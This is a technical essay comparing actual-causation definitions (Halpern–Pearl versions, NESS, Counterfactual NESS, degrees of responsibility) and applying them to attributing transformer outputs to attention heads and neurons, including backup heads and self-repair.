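Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both older ones. A single event that counts as a cause under the 2005 definition also counts under the 2001 definition, because the 2005 clause only adds requirements. The definitions therefore became stricter for single events over time.

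### The 300 components

In the running example, switching off 199 components other than component 17, by giving them their replacement values, leaves 101 that supply 2.02. This is just over the threshold of 2.01, so the model outputs "Rome". Switching off component 17 as well reduces the total to 2.00 and changes the output to "Paris", which satisfies AC2(a). AC2(b) also holds, because switching any of the 199 back on only adds to the total. Component 17 is therefore a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, and so is each of the other 299 components.

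This calculation is the same as the one for NESS. The 101 components that the contingency leaves on form a minimal sufficient set containing component 17, and the 199 that it switches off are the rest. In this case, the older definitions are as permissive as NESS.

Under the 2015 version, by contrast, component 17 is not a cause. Removing it leaves a margin of 3.97, and freezing other components at their actual values changes nothing, because the gains are fixed and the components keep those values anyway. The causes are sets of 200 components. Every such set is minimal, because removing all 200 flips the output and removing only 199 does not. There are about 4.2 × 10⁸¹ of these causes, and component 17 is part of two thirds of them. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense.

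The number of members in a cause reflects how much redundancy there was:

| Structure | Minimal sufficient sets | Causes in the 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (1.5, 1.5; *T* = 2) | the two together | each one alone |
| Either enough (2.5, 2.5; *T* = 2) | each one alone | the two together |
| Any two of three (1, 1, 1; *T* = 1.5) | any two | any two |
| Running example | any 101 | any 200 |

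The 2015 version treats the first two rows differently, which Halpern considers arguably an advantage. Under the older versions, each component is a cause in both rows.

Whether something counts as a cause or only part of one depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and someone drops a lit match there, and either is enough to burn it. In the simplest model, the two together are the cause, so each is only part of it. Halpern adds variables for whether the fire came from the match alone, the lightning alone, or both. If we hold the first two variables at "no" and remove the lightning, the forest doesn't burn, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself.

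We can do the same to a network. Suppose we add one variable for each possible size of the margin, and let the output be "Rome" if any variable for a positive margin is on. In the actual run, only the variable for 3.99 is on. If we hold all the others off and remove component 17, the margin falls to 3.97, but the variable for 3.97 is held off. No variable is on, so the output is no longer "Rome" and component 17 is a full cause. Any suppressor would also become a full cause, because removing it changes the margin too. Halpern defends such results by arguing that including these variables shows that we care how the result came about. For a network, that means explaining why the margin was exactly 3.99, which was not the original puzzle.

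### A proof that the verdicts match

The agreement requires only that the components are all in one layer, so that none responds to another, and that each has just two possible values, its actual value and its replacement value. Under these assumptions, a component belongs to some minimal strongly sufficient set exactly when it is part of a cause in the 2015 version. The gains don't have to be equal or additive, and some components may be suppressors.

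A *flip set* is a set of components that changes the output when all its members, and nothing else, are switched off. Freezing other components at their actual values has no effect here, so the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition are the minimal flip sets. A set *S* is strongly sufficient if the output stays the same no matter which components outside *S* are switched off. So *S* is strongly sufficient exactly when it shares at least one member with every flip set.

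- Suppose *c* belongs to a minimal strongly sufficient set *S*. Without *c*, the set is no longer strongly sufficient, so it misses some flip set entirely. Shrink that flip set to a minimal one, *F*. The whole of *S* must share a member with *F*, and only *c* is left to be that member. So *c* is in *F*, which is a 2015 cause.
- Suppose *c* belongs to a minimal flip set *F*. Take *c* together with everything outside *F*. A flip set that missed this collection would have to fit inside *F* without *c*, which is impossible because *F* is minimal. The collection is therefore strongly sufficient. Shrink it to a minimal strongly sufficient set. That set must still share a member with *F*, and *c* is the only one available, so it contains *c*.

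In the running example, the minimal flip sets are all the blocks of 200. A set shares a member with every such block exactly when it has at least 101 members. (Some algorithms that search for sufficient sets exploit the same pairing.)

The older Halpern–Pearl definitions also match NESS. Under the same assumptions, choosing a contingency means choosing which components to switch off. Let *S* be the candidate and the other components that stay on. AC2(a) requires *S* to be insufficient without the candidate, and the 2001 form of AC2(b) requires *S* to be sufficient with it. These two requirements are Wright's wording of NESS under the fixed-value rule.

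The 2005 form of AC2(b) lets one switch components back on, so *S* must be strongly sufficient. Any component that meets the 2005 clauses therefore passes Halpern's NESS test. Any component that passes the test also meets the clauses. Suppose *S* is strongly sufficient but the remainder, *S* without *c*, is not. Then adding some actual facts to the remainder makes it insufficient. Those facts can't include *c*, since any set of actual facts containing all of *S* is sufficient. Adding *c* to the enlarged remainder therefore gives a set that meets both 2005 clauses.

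For one layer of on/off components, Halpern's NESS test and the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition identify the same components as causes, and these are also the components that are parts of causes under the 2015 definition. The any-value rule gives the same result because, when components have only two values, allowing any value outside the set is the same as allowing any mixture of actual and replacement values. Only the 2001 definition can count more components as causes, and only if some set is sufficient without being strongly sufficient.

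### Values that no component had

The two tests no longer agree when a component can take values other than "actual" and "replaced". With gains of 5, 5 and 1 and a threshold of 4.5, the component with gain 1 fails NESS because it never completes a sufficient set. But if each of the larger components can contribute anything from 0 to 5, a contingency can set one to 4 and the other to 0. The total is 5 with the smallest component and 4 without it, so the output depends on that component. Undoing any part of the contingency only raises the total, so AC2(b) holds, and the smallest component is a cause under both the 2001 and 2005 versions.

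NESS still excludes the component that contributed 1, since neither larger component actually contributed 4. The 2015 version also excludes it, because removing both 5s flips the output while leaving the 1 in place, and no minimal flip set includes the 1.

Halpern discusses another pair of polluting companies, which dump 100 and 60 kilograms when 80 would kill the fish. As with the earlier pair, the older versions of the definition count the smaller polluter as a cause only if the larger could have dumped some intermediate amount. The 2015 version counts only the larger polluter. Halpern isn't sure which verdict is right. The law would typically count the smaller polluter, but he doubts that its status as a cause should depend on what the other company could have done.

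Dyrkolbotn argues that the smaller contributor is a cause. In his example, Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison, and Julie gives him a whole one. Jane is a cause of his death under the 2001 and 2005 Halpern–Pearl definitions, but not under NESS or the 2015 definition. However, Jane becomes part of the cause under the 2015 definition if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, because Bob would then have survived only if both women had given less. Replacing Julie with two people who each give 99% of a lethal dose also makes Jane part of the cause, even though her share of the total is smaller.

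He proposes that we should dismiss a contributor as preempted only if some variable shows that something blocked its contribution, as Billy's failure to hit the bottle does. Nothing shows that Julie's dose blocked Jane's.

NESS can fail to count an active component as a cause, which is a serious objection to using it on a network. With gains of 5 and 4.4 and a threshold of 4.5, the 4.4 is not a cause, although it was active, nothing blocked it, and it nearly sufficed alone. Wright can count it by describing the larger gain as "at least" 0.2, which in effect brings back the intermediate values. But neither redescribing the gain nor allowing intermediate values has a natural stopping point, since a gain of 0.001 would then count as a cause too.

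#### A vote against the winner

Allowing contingencies with non-actual values can also make something count as a cause of a result it worked against. Halpern discusses a case from Livengood's *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* (2013), in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the older definitions, all 17 of A's voters are causes of the victory and B's two voters are not. Adding a candidate C who gets no votes makes B's voters causes too. In the contingency where eight of A's voters switch to C, A beats C by nine votes to eight. If one of B's voters also switches to C, A and C tie, so A's victory in that contingency depends on that person voting for B.

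The 2015 version avoids this, because its causes are groups of A's voters and include none of B's. (Halpern gives the size of these groups as ten, but eight seems to be right, since eight voters switching to B would make it 10–9 for B.) NESS also avoids it under the any-value rule. Any ten votes for A guarantee the win, but nine votes for A together with both votes for B do not, because the other eight people could all vote for B.

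However, NESS again gives the bad result if removing a vote always means moving it to C. Nine votes for A and two for B are then a sufficient set against eight for C, and each vote for B is necessary for that set to be sufficient. The same could happen in a network with three leading tokens. Suppose a component promotes "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt, and its replacement value comes from a prompt on which it promotes "London". The component could then count as a cause of "Rome" because it did not promote "London". Checking the components of each cause against the ordinary margin, "Rome" minus "Paris", would reveal this.

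### A loaded gun, two scanners and an idle component

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found the example that led to the 2005 revision. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version also requires that, given A's loading, the prisoner still die when only part of that contingency holds. If C doesn't shoot and B acts as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. It also fails the NESS test, because it is not a necessary part of any set of actual conditions sufficient for the death.

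A suppressor can create the same problem in the threshold model. Suppose the gains are 10, 5 and −5, and *T* is 4.5. With the other two components switched off, the component with gain 5 is sufficient, so it is a cause under the 2001 version and under Wright's wording with the fixed-value rule. But the suppressor was active, and switching it back on lowers the total from 5 to 0, so the component is not a cause under the 2005 version or strong sufficiency.

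NESS can also be more permissive than the older definitions, as a case from Halpern shows. A and B both vote for a candidate. A's vote is enough for the candidate to win, and so is B's if two optical scanners both record it. A has access to the scanners and will set them to zero if she doesn't vote for the candidate. Both scanners read 1, and the candidate wins.

NESS counts each scanner's reading as a cause because the two readings together guarantee the win whatever A does, and one alone does not. The 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition counts only the pair as a cause. A single reading can affect the outcome only if A doesn't vote for the candidate, but then the other scanner reads 0 and the first reading isn't enough to win. The contingency can also set the other scanner to 1, but the 2005 definition then requires the candidate to win even when only A's vote is changed, and in that case the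 candidate loses.

Halpern proves that under the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, a cause can't consist of several events when no other variable affects the candidates. Such causes are therefore impossible in a single layer, but they are possible in a real transformer, where later components take the output of earlier ones as input.

Beckers supplies a case in the other direction. The result *E* occurs if *C* and *D* both occur, or if *A* occurs, and *A* occurs exactly when *D* doesn't:

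$$E = (C \land D) \lor A, \qquad A = \lnot D.$$

In the actual situation, *C* occurs and *D* does not, so *A* occurs and produces *E*. *C* could produce *E* only together with *D*, so it contributed nothing. The 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition still counts *C* as a cause, because if *D* had occurred, *A* would not have, and *E* would have depended on *C*. Undoing any part of that contingency leaves *E* in place. Beckers's version of NESS does not count *C* as a cause, because *A* is sufficient alone, while *C* and the absence of *D* are not sufficient if *A* can take any value.

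Halpern's version of NESS agrees with the 2005 definition here. If *C* occurs, *E* follows whether or not *D* occurs, because *A* brings about *E* when *D* is absent. So *C* is sufficient for *E* in every context, and remains so when one adds actual facts. Beckers considers only the equation for *E*, so he doesn't count what *A* would do towards the sufficiency of *C*. His verdict seems better for a network, where it would be odd to call an idle component a cause because a backup would produce the output.

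| Candidate | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 300 components | cause | cause | part of a cause | cause |
| The 1 in 5, 5, 1, with intermediate values | cause | cause | no | no |
| A voter for B in the 17–2–0 vote | cause | cause | no | no |
| Loading B's gun | cause | no | no | no |
| One scanner's reading | cause | only with the other | no | cause |
| *C* in Beckers's case | cause | cause | part of a cause | Beckers: no; Halpern: cause |

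Several of these verdicts, including those for the scanners under the 2001 and 2015 versions, come from applying the definitions rather than from the papers. The verdicts in the NESS column are based on the assumption that a set must be sufficient whatever happens outside it.

Every member of a NESS set has the value it actually had, whereas a contingency in the older Halpern–Pearl definitions can give variables values they never had. The older definitions therefore usually accept more candidates as causes, but AC2(b) can exclude some that NESS accepts. Andreas and Guenther (2022) have since proposed an account without contingencies. They remove information about what happened and check whether the effect still follows from the candidate, which is closer to the idea of a sufficient set.

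In practice, the difference can disappear if a researcher chooses the second prompt carelessly. Halpern proves that, under certain conditions, a cause in the 2005 version also passes his NESS test relative to two contexts, the actual one and another that matches the contingency. For the gains of 5, 5 and 1, the second context would be a prompt on which the larger components contribute 4 and 0 and the smallest contributes nothing. Relative to that prompt, the 1 is a sufficient set by itself. A researcher who picks a new second prompt to suit each candidate is therefore in effect using Halpern–Pearl contingencies. The stricter test requires choosing the second prompt before looking at the candidates.

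### Counting only normal contingencies

All of these tests count many weak contributors as causes, and Halpern's first remedy is to ignore far-fetched contingencies. In his example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin who had meant to poison it changed his mind, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. But the victim survives if there is no poison *or* there is an antidote, the same structure as a forest fire that either lightning or a match could start. The older definitions therefore count the antidote as a cause, and so does NESS, since the antidote is sufficient for survival.

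No definition that looks only at the equations can separate the two cases. Halpern therefore gives every possible state of the world a rank, with higher ranks for less normal states. AC2(a) may use a contingency only if some state that contains the changed values is at least as normal as what actually happened:

$$\text{rank}(\text{contingency}) \le \text{rank}(\text{actual}).$$

If the normality ranking makes poisoned coffee without an antidote less normal than unpoisoned coffee with one, the antidote is no longer a cause. The ranking has to be chosen carefully, because Halpern's sample ranking gives both cases rank 1, which would make the antidote a cause again.

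He first considered requiring the contingency to be strictly more normal than the actual state. That rule gives the wrong result for an election won 6–5. If all voting patterns are equally normal, no contingency is more normal than what happened, so no voter is a cause. Under the weaker rule, equal ranks exclude nobody, so all six voters would remain causes, as would all 300 components.

Normality can't rule out a misleading contingency that is more normal than what actually happened. Suppose an engineer switches a train to the right-hand track when both tracks are blocked, and the train doesn't arrive. If the left track had been clear, which is more normal than its being blocked, the switch would have made the difference. Under the older definitions, the switch is therefore a cause. Halpern credits this objection to Schumacher and notes that the 2015 version doesn't count the switch as a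 cause by itself.

It is also unclear whether normality captures how people judge causes. *Following the FAD* reports evidence that the 2005 version and two theories that add normality all fail to match people's judgements in several variations on a simple case. It suggests that people's causal judgements are partly judgements about responsibility.

#### What would be normal for an activation?

Using a component's average as its normal value gives it a single default. Halpern objects to this kind of default because what is normal depends on the circumstances. A doctor normally treats patients assigned to her, but not another doctor's patients. Likewise, a feature for French landmarks is normally inactive, but it is normally active on a prompt about the Louvre.

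A ranking that took this into account could solve the problem of inactive features. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, where the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated Billy, so without a ranking, their failure to do so is also a cause of his illness. Halpern gives rank 2 to the actual state, rank 1 to a state where the assigned doctor treats Billy, and rank 3 to a state where another doctor does. With this ranking, only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. Similarly, a feature that usually promotes "Paris" only on prompts about France would not be a cause of "Rome" just because it was inactive. A feature that usually fires on prompts about ancient buildings, but did not fire here, could still be a cause.

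For the 300 active components, however, a ranking tends to exclude either nothing or almost everything. If the replacement values come from "The Louvre is in", for example, the contingency requires 200 particular components to have their Louvre values. The model's state on the Louvre prompt is an ordinary state that contains all those values. If the two prompts are equally normal, Halpern's condition holds and every component remains a cause.

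One could instead rank the patched state itself, with 100 components at their Colosseum values and 200 at their Louvre values. Probably no prompt produces that mixture, so a strict ranking would reject it. But changing only one component also creates a mixture that no prompt produces, so the same ranking could reject but-for causes as well. A workable rule would have to tolerate small departures from ordinary states, perhaps by accepting a patched state if the activations in later layers stay within the range that similar prompts produce. That would guard against damage caused by patching, but it wouldn't distinguish a gain of 0.02 that helps identify Rome from one that arose by chance.

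### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's remedy keeps the weak contributors as causes but grades them. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* explains, they define a cause's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where *N* is the smallest number of changes needed before the result depends on that cause. In the 11–0 election, *N* is 5 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. Something that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

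For component 17, *N* is 199, so its degree of responsibility is 1/200. The 2015 version gives the same figure for one layer of on/off components, because *N* + 1 is the size of the smallest cause that the component is part of. The degree measures how far a component was from being decisive, so a researcher can use it to work out how many others to switch off before an experiment on component 17 will show anything. The 300 degrees add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of a whole, unlike the Shapley values of 1/300 each.

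The degrees of responsibility depend on which values the components can take. With gains of 5, 5 and 1 and only on/off values, each component with gain 5 has a responsibility of 1/2 and the one with gain 1 has none. If intermediate values are possible, the smallest component needs two changes, setting the other two to 4 and 0, so its responsibility is 1/3, which is surprisingly close to 1/2 for a component with a fifth of the gain.

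Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which averages responsibility over the situations that an agent thinks possible. If ten marksmen fire and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern suggests using blame for the smaller polluter, which can have some blame even when it isn't a cause under the 2015 version. An attention head has no beliefs, but the average could use the researcher's beliefs instead. A researcher unsure which second prompt to use could calculate each component's responsibility under several and report the average.

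Accidental contributors remain a problem. Suppose the 300 gains vary slightly around 0.02, and another component has a gain of 0.0001 that has nothing to do with Rome. Making this stray component decisive requires switching off about 200 of the others, so its responsibility is about 1/200, nearly the same as for a component with 200 times its gain. Responsibility depends only on how many other components must change. Unlike the Shapley value, it doesn't reflect how much the candidate contributed.

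## When components respond to one another

Removing a head from a real transformer changes the gains that are fixed in the threshold model. Some later components support the output more or oppose it less, because their input has changed. The final normalisation also rescales everything that remains.

### Heads that take over

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives a drink to somebody. Three attention heads, called *name movers*, copy "Mary" to the output. Replacing the outputs of all three with averages from similar sentences about other people lowered the margin of "Mary" over "John" by only 5%, because eight other heads, called *backup name movers*, made up for much of the loss.

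*Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured a somewhat larger loss from removing the three heads, 0.28 out of a margin of 2.57. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If gains were fixed, that ratio would be exactly 1.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They took 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of this recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late layers of neurons, which lowered the leading token's score less than before. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off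 random parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backups, but something else must produce the effect in this model.

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads while several models processed ordinary text. They found compensation, or *self-repair*, in every model, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They also saw the backup name movers copying names in ordinary text with nothing removed, which suggests that these heads have a regular function and do not exist as spares. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that further training on the names task steadily increased self-repair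 of one name mover for a while.

### What rescaling can and cannot change

Suppose we remove a component with gain *g* and hold every later component at its original output. Only the final normalisation can still respond. If it divided the running total by $\sigma$ before the removal and by $\sigma'$ afterwards, Rushing and Nanda's formula for a logit gives, for the margin,

$$\text{new margin} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{old margin} - g).$$

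The ratio is usually above 1 because components that support the same token tend to push the running total in similar directions. Removing one makes the total smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in a small model, on the tokens where that head contributed most. It exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

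Even a small change in scale can hide a weak contributor. In the running example, removing component 17 would lower the margin from 3.99 to 3.97 if the scale stayed fixed. If the scale ratio is 1.01, the margin instead rises to 4.01, and component 17 looks like a suppressor even though it helped "Rome".

As long as the final normalisation adds no constant, it only multiplies the margin between the two tokens by a positive number, so it never changes which token leads. This rescaling doesn't affect which sets of components suffice for the output. It does distort measured gains, so a researcher who wants to add up gains should hold the scale fixed while measuring them, as Rushing and Nanda also recommend. The same reasoning doesn't apply to normalisation steps inside the network, because they change the inputs to later components.

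### More support or less opposition?

Two papers from late 2026 measured where the compensation comes from. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the names task again and split the repair into parts. They set to zero the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that did most to promote the right name, and the rest of the network compensated for 0.97 of the loss in the margin. Other heads and neuron layers supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more, and suppressor heads supplied 0.32 by opposing the name less. Rescaling accounted for the remainder.

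They then removed a similar contribution, about 0.8, from models of six sizes. They ran each model once with later components free to respond, and again with the main backups and suppressors frozen at their original outputs. The results for four of the models were:

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in margin, free to respond | Fall in margin, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
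| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means that the margin rose. The two smallest models more than compensated for the loss, while the largest compensated for about a third of it. Freezing the selected heads restored most of the missing damage. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, freezing them caused twice the expected damage, presumably because components after the frozen heads also reacted.

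Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent backups respond steadily to changes in an earlier component's signal rather than switching on when it fails. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They reduced these neurons' signal in steps and then reversed it, rather than deleting the neurons. A backup that switches on only after a failure should show no change at first and then a sudden one. Of 81 later units, 68 changed steadily with the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal settings predicted the responses at two further settings well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the method could reach also changed steadily, all in the opposite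 direction to the signal.

On this account, the later units were already opposing the signal, and removing the signal releases them. This is good evidence, at least for these tasks, against the idea that a backup stays idle until another component fails. The evidence that release explains all self-repair is weaker, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights favour words about truth and falsehood. The larger share of self-repair in GPT-2 XL also came from components outside the suppressor group, although some of these may have been opposing the answer too.

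Under the NESS test, a component's role depends on how much it contributed in the intact run. A head that opposed "Mary" was a suppressor, regardless of what it would have done later. A head that contributed nothing was idle, whether because it had not received an activating signal or because two of its inputs cancelled out.

### The trainee and the supervisor

McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produced it or to the parts that would have compensated. They suggested Halpern's work on actual causation as a way to answer. NESS gives a fairly clear answer too, and Beckers shows how with his trainee assassin. This time the trainee keeps his nerve and kills the victim. The supervisor, who would have fired if he hadn't, does nothing. In equations,

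$$\text{Death} = \text{Trainee fires} \lor \text{Supervisor fires}, \qquad \text{Supervisor fires} = \lnot\,\text{Trainee fires}.$$

The trainee's shot passes the NESS test because it is enough for the death whatever the supervisor does, and removing it leaves an empty set, which guarantees nothing. The supervisor never fired, so a set of actual conditions cannot include a shot by her. Her inaction also fails the test, because the trainee's shot is enough without it.

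A primary head with a silent backup works the same way. Suppose again that head A has a gain of 3, the threshold *T* is 2, and head B contributes nothing unless someone removes A, in which case it contributes 2.5. A is sufficient alone and passes. B adds nothing to any set and fails. (Under the any-value rule, this assumes that B could not have pushed towards the rival token by 1 or more, since its restraint would then count.)

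*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully silent backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head until the primary head is removed. Before then, the two can have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and the same lack of effect when removed. NESS treats them alike, which seems right for explaining an output that neither helped to produce, but would be a bad way to predict what the model will do after someone edits it.

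### A backup that was already working

Real backup heads are often less clear-cut than the supervisor example. Wang and colleagues found that four of their eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers before the removal. Such a head is both a duplicate and a reserve, because it already contributes and would add more after the removal.

For example, suppose three primary heads each have a gain of 0.8 and *T* is 2. A backup contributes 0.5, and adds another 0.6 for each primary head that someone removes. These numbers are invented, but the steady response resembles what Ahmad and colleagues measured. The margin then depends on what the researcher does with the backup:

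| Primary heads removed | Backup free to respond | Backup frozen at 0.5 | Backup removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

If the backup may respond, no number of removals among the primary heads changes the output. If it is frozen, removing two is enough.

Under the fixed-value rule, all four heads pass the NESS test. The three primary heads are sufficient together, with a total of 2.4. Any two of them plus the backup are also sufficient, with 2.1, and the backup is necessary to that set because two primary heads supply only 1.6. Only the 0.5 that the backup actually contributed counts in the test, not the further 1.8 it could have supplied.

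### Freezing later components or letting them respond

The fixed-value rule gives that answer because it holds the backup at zero whenever the backup is outside the set. A researcher could instead fix only the members of the set, hold the other primary heads at their replacement values, and let the backup respond. The empty set is then sufficient, because the backup reaches 2.3 when all the primary heads are at their replacement values. This makes the empty set the only minimal sufficient set, so no head belongs to one and the output has no cause under this rule.

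Under Wright's wording, some heads still count as causes. Two primary heads are sufficient with the backup fixed at 0.5, and one alone is not, so each primary head passes the test. The backup now fails, because leaving it out of a set frees it to respond, and the output then always occurs. Strong sufficiency gives the same verdicts, since any two primary heads stay sufficient after adding the fact that the backup contributed only 0.5. The backup, which did add 0.5 to the margin, is therefore a cause if the researcher holds it at zero when it is outside the set, but not if the researcher lets it respond.

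McGrath and colleagues describe the same choice as one between a component's *direct effect*, measured with everything else held at its original value, and its *total effect*, measured with everything else free to react. The direct effect seems closer to what NESS tests, which is how the output came about on this occasion. The total effect is better for predicting how the network would respond to damage. In the 410-million-parameter model that Gupta and colleagues tested, an experimenter who let everything respond would conclude that the removed heads had slightly hurt the right answer. With the other heads frozen, the same removal eliminated nearly all of what the removed heads had contributed.

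Freezing can create states the network would never reach. Suppose head A contributes 3, a suppressor subtracts a third of whatever A contributes, another head contributes 3, and *T* is 2.5. The margin is 2.5. If we remove A and let the suppressor respond, the margin falls to 0.5 and the output stays the same. If we freeze the suppressor instead, it still subtracts 1 even though A is gone, and the margin falls to −0.5. A then counts as a but-for cause, but only because its contribution offset suppression that A itself triggered.

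A possible compromise would let a suppressor's contribution rise to zero but no further, and would prevent any component from adding support that it didn't give in the actual run. In Gemma 2, Ahmad and colleagues saw one neuron's contribution go from −2.1 to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the main signal. The compromise would allow the change from −2.1 to zero and ignore the rest. The suppressor's reaction would still count as part of what the primary head did, but support that was absent from the actual run would not. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule, and it would be awkward to apply where many components react at once.

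Restoring components into a run on another prompt largely avoids rescue by backup heads. If that prompt is about different people, a backup head in that run has no "Mary" to copy. But the result depends on the prompt chosen, as it would with any replacement value.

### Causes that work through other components

Freezing everything downstream also hides the effects of components that work only through others. In the names task, some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Other heads pass this information to the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". If a researcher freezes the name movers, the earlier heads have almost no effect on the answer, even though the name movers depend on them.

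Beckers's chains of direct NESS causes allow these components to count as causes again. The heads that detect the repetition can be causes of "Mary" because they affected heads that affected the name movers.

Chains make causation *transitive*, meaning that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. This is convenient for a network with many layers, but it also makes some very odd things count as causes.

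In the version where the trainee loses his nerve, his failure to fire makes the supervisor fire, and her shot kills the victim. Both links hold, so his failure to fire is a NESS cause of the death. Yet if he had fired, his shot would also have been a cause, so he causes the death whatever he does. In the network, suppose head A is inactive on some prompt, which releases head B, and B's contribution of 2.5 produces "Rome". Then A's inactivity is a cause of "Rome", although A would have promoted "Rome" more strongly if it had been active. In the rock-throwing case, the corresponding verdict is that Suzy causes the bottle to break by not throwing, which Beckers calls "unacceptable".

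Mueller illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but few people would say that the boulder kept the hiker alive. In Mueller's view, dependence in neural networks generally won't be transitive either, because so many routes connect one component to another.

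### Counterfactual NESS

Beckers's repair, which he calls *Counterfactual NESS*, adds a condition about the route. A route is the list of variables that a chain passes through between the candidate and the result, and it is empty if the candidate acts directly. The candidate passes if

- it is a NESS cause of the result along some route, and
- it could have had some other value at which it would not cause the result along that route, or along any route that uses only some of the same variables.

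When the trainee fires, he kills the victim directly, so the route is empty, meaning it contains no variables. If he hadn't fired, he would have caused the death only through the supervisor, who is not on that route, so his shot passes the test. When he loses his nerve, the route runs through the supervisor. If he had fired, he would have caused the death along the empty route, which counts as part of every other route because it contains no variables. His failure to fire therefore fails the test, leaving only the supervisor's shot as a cause. The same steps exclude the boulder.

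For the two heads, A passes the test when it is active. When A is inactive and B takes over, B passes the test but A's inactivity does not. The test also improves on an earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens, which left out routes and so did not count the trainee who fires as a cause of the death.

The repair depends on which variables the model includes. If we add a variable for whether the trainee's bullet hits the victim, firing kills only through the hit. When the trainee loses his nerve, the actual route to the death runs through the supervisor, while the route from firing would have run through the hit. Neither route is part of the other, so his failure to fire counts as a cause again. The rock-throwing case avoids this problem because Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't, which puts the variable for her hit on both routes.

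This problem doesn't arise for a head that adds directly to the final margin, provided that the head would have been a direct cause when active. It can arise for a head that acts only through later components. If such a head would have promoted "Rome" through one neuron, and its silence releases a backup that doesn't depend on that neuron, its silence still counts as a cause under Counterfactual NESS.

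The result also depends on how many values a component can take. If A can only be active or inactive, its silence fails Beckers's condition. But if A could also have contributed −3, the total with B's 2.5 would have been −0.5, and the model would have output "Paris". At that value A would not have caused "Rome" by any route, so its silence would meet the condition. Beckers's examples involve events that either happen or don't, and his condition needs only one suitable alternative. The values of an activation that can take thousands of them will often include one.

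### How many components pass?

When chains can run through every layer, the number of possible causes becomes enormous. GPT-2 small has ten layers between its first and last, each with 12 heads. A chain from a head in the first layer to one in the last has 13 options at each of these layers, because it can pass through any one of the 12 heads or skip the layer. That gives 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, chains between a single pair of heads, ignoring token positions and neurons.

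Many of these chains will satisfy the definition if each link has to explain an exact number. Suppose head B contributed 2.5, and hundreds of earlier components slightly influenced that number. Under Beckers's definition of sufficiency, a set guarantees 2.5 only if it fixes every input that could have changed it. Each of those inputs is therefore necessary for the set to be sufficient, including the ones that reduced B's contribution. The same reasoning applies to the components that influenced those inputs, and so on back to the first layer. Chained NESS then counts nearly every component that had any influence on B as a cause of "Rome".

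Describing the link more loosely, as "B contributed more than 2", removes some of them. The question then has the same form as the one about the output, so most inputs that lowered B's contribution will fail the test, and nearly all that raised it will pass.

Counterfactual NESS also excludes an early component if it would still have caused "Rome" through the same route at every value it could have had. For example, it excludes a component that can only move B's contribution between 2.49 and 2.51. But it can readmit a component that would have broken the route at some extreme value, so the number of components that pass depends on the range of values the researcher considers possible.

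Dropping every component that doesn't affect the output by itself would give a much shorter list, but it would lose much of the explanation. Mueller discusses a small model that continues numbered lists, in which an earlier study had found a late-layer feature that promotes the next number. The published circuit didn't show where that feature came from. Mueller searched for causes of the feature instead of causes of the output and found a sensible sequence in which some features detected particular numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing lists. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample.

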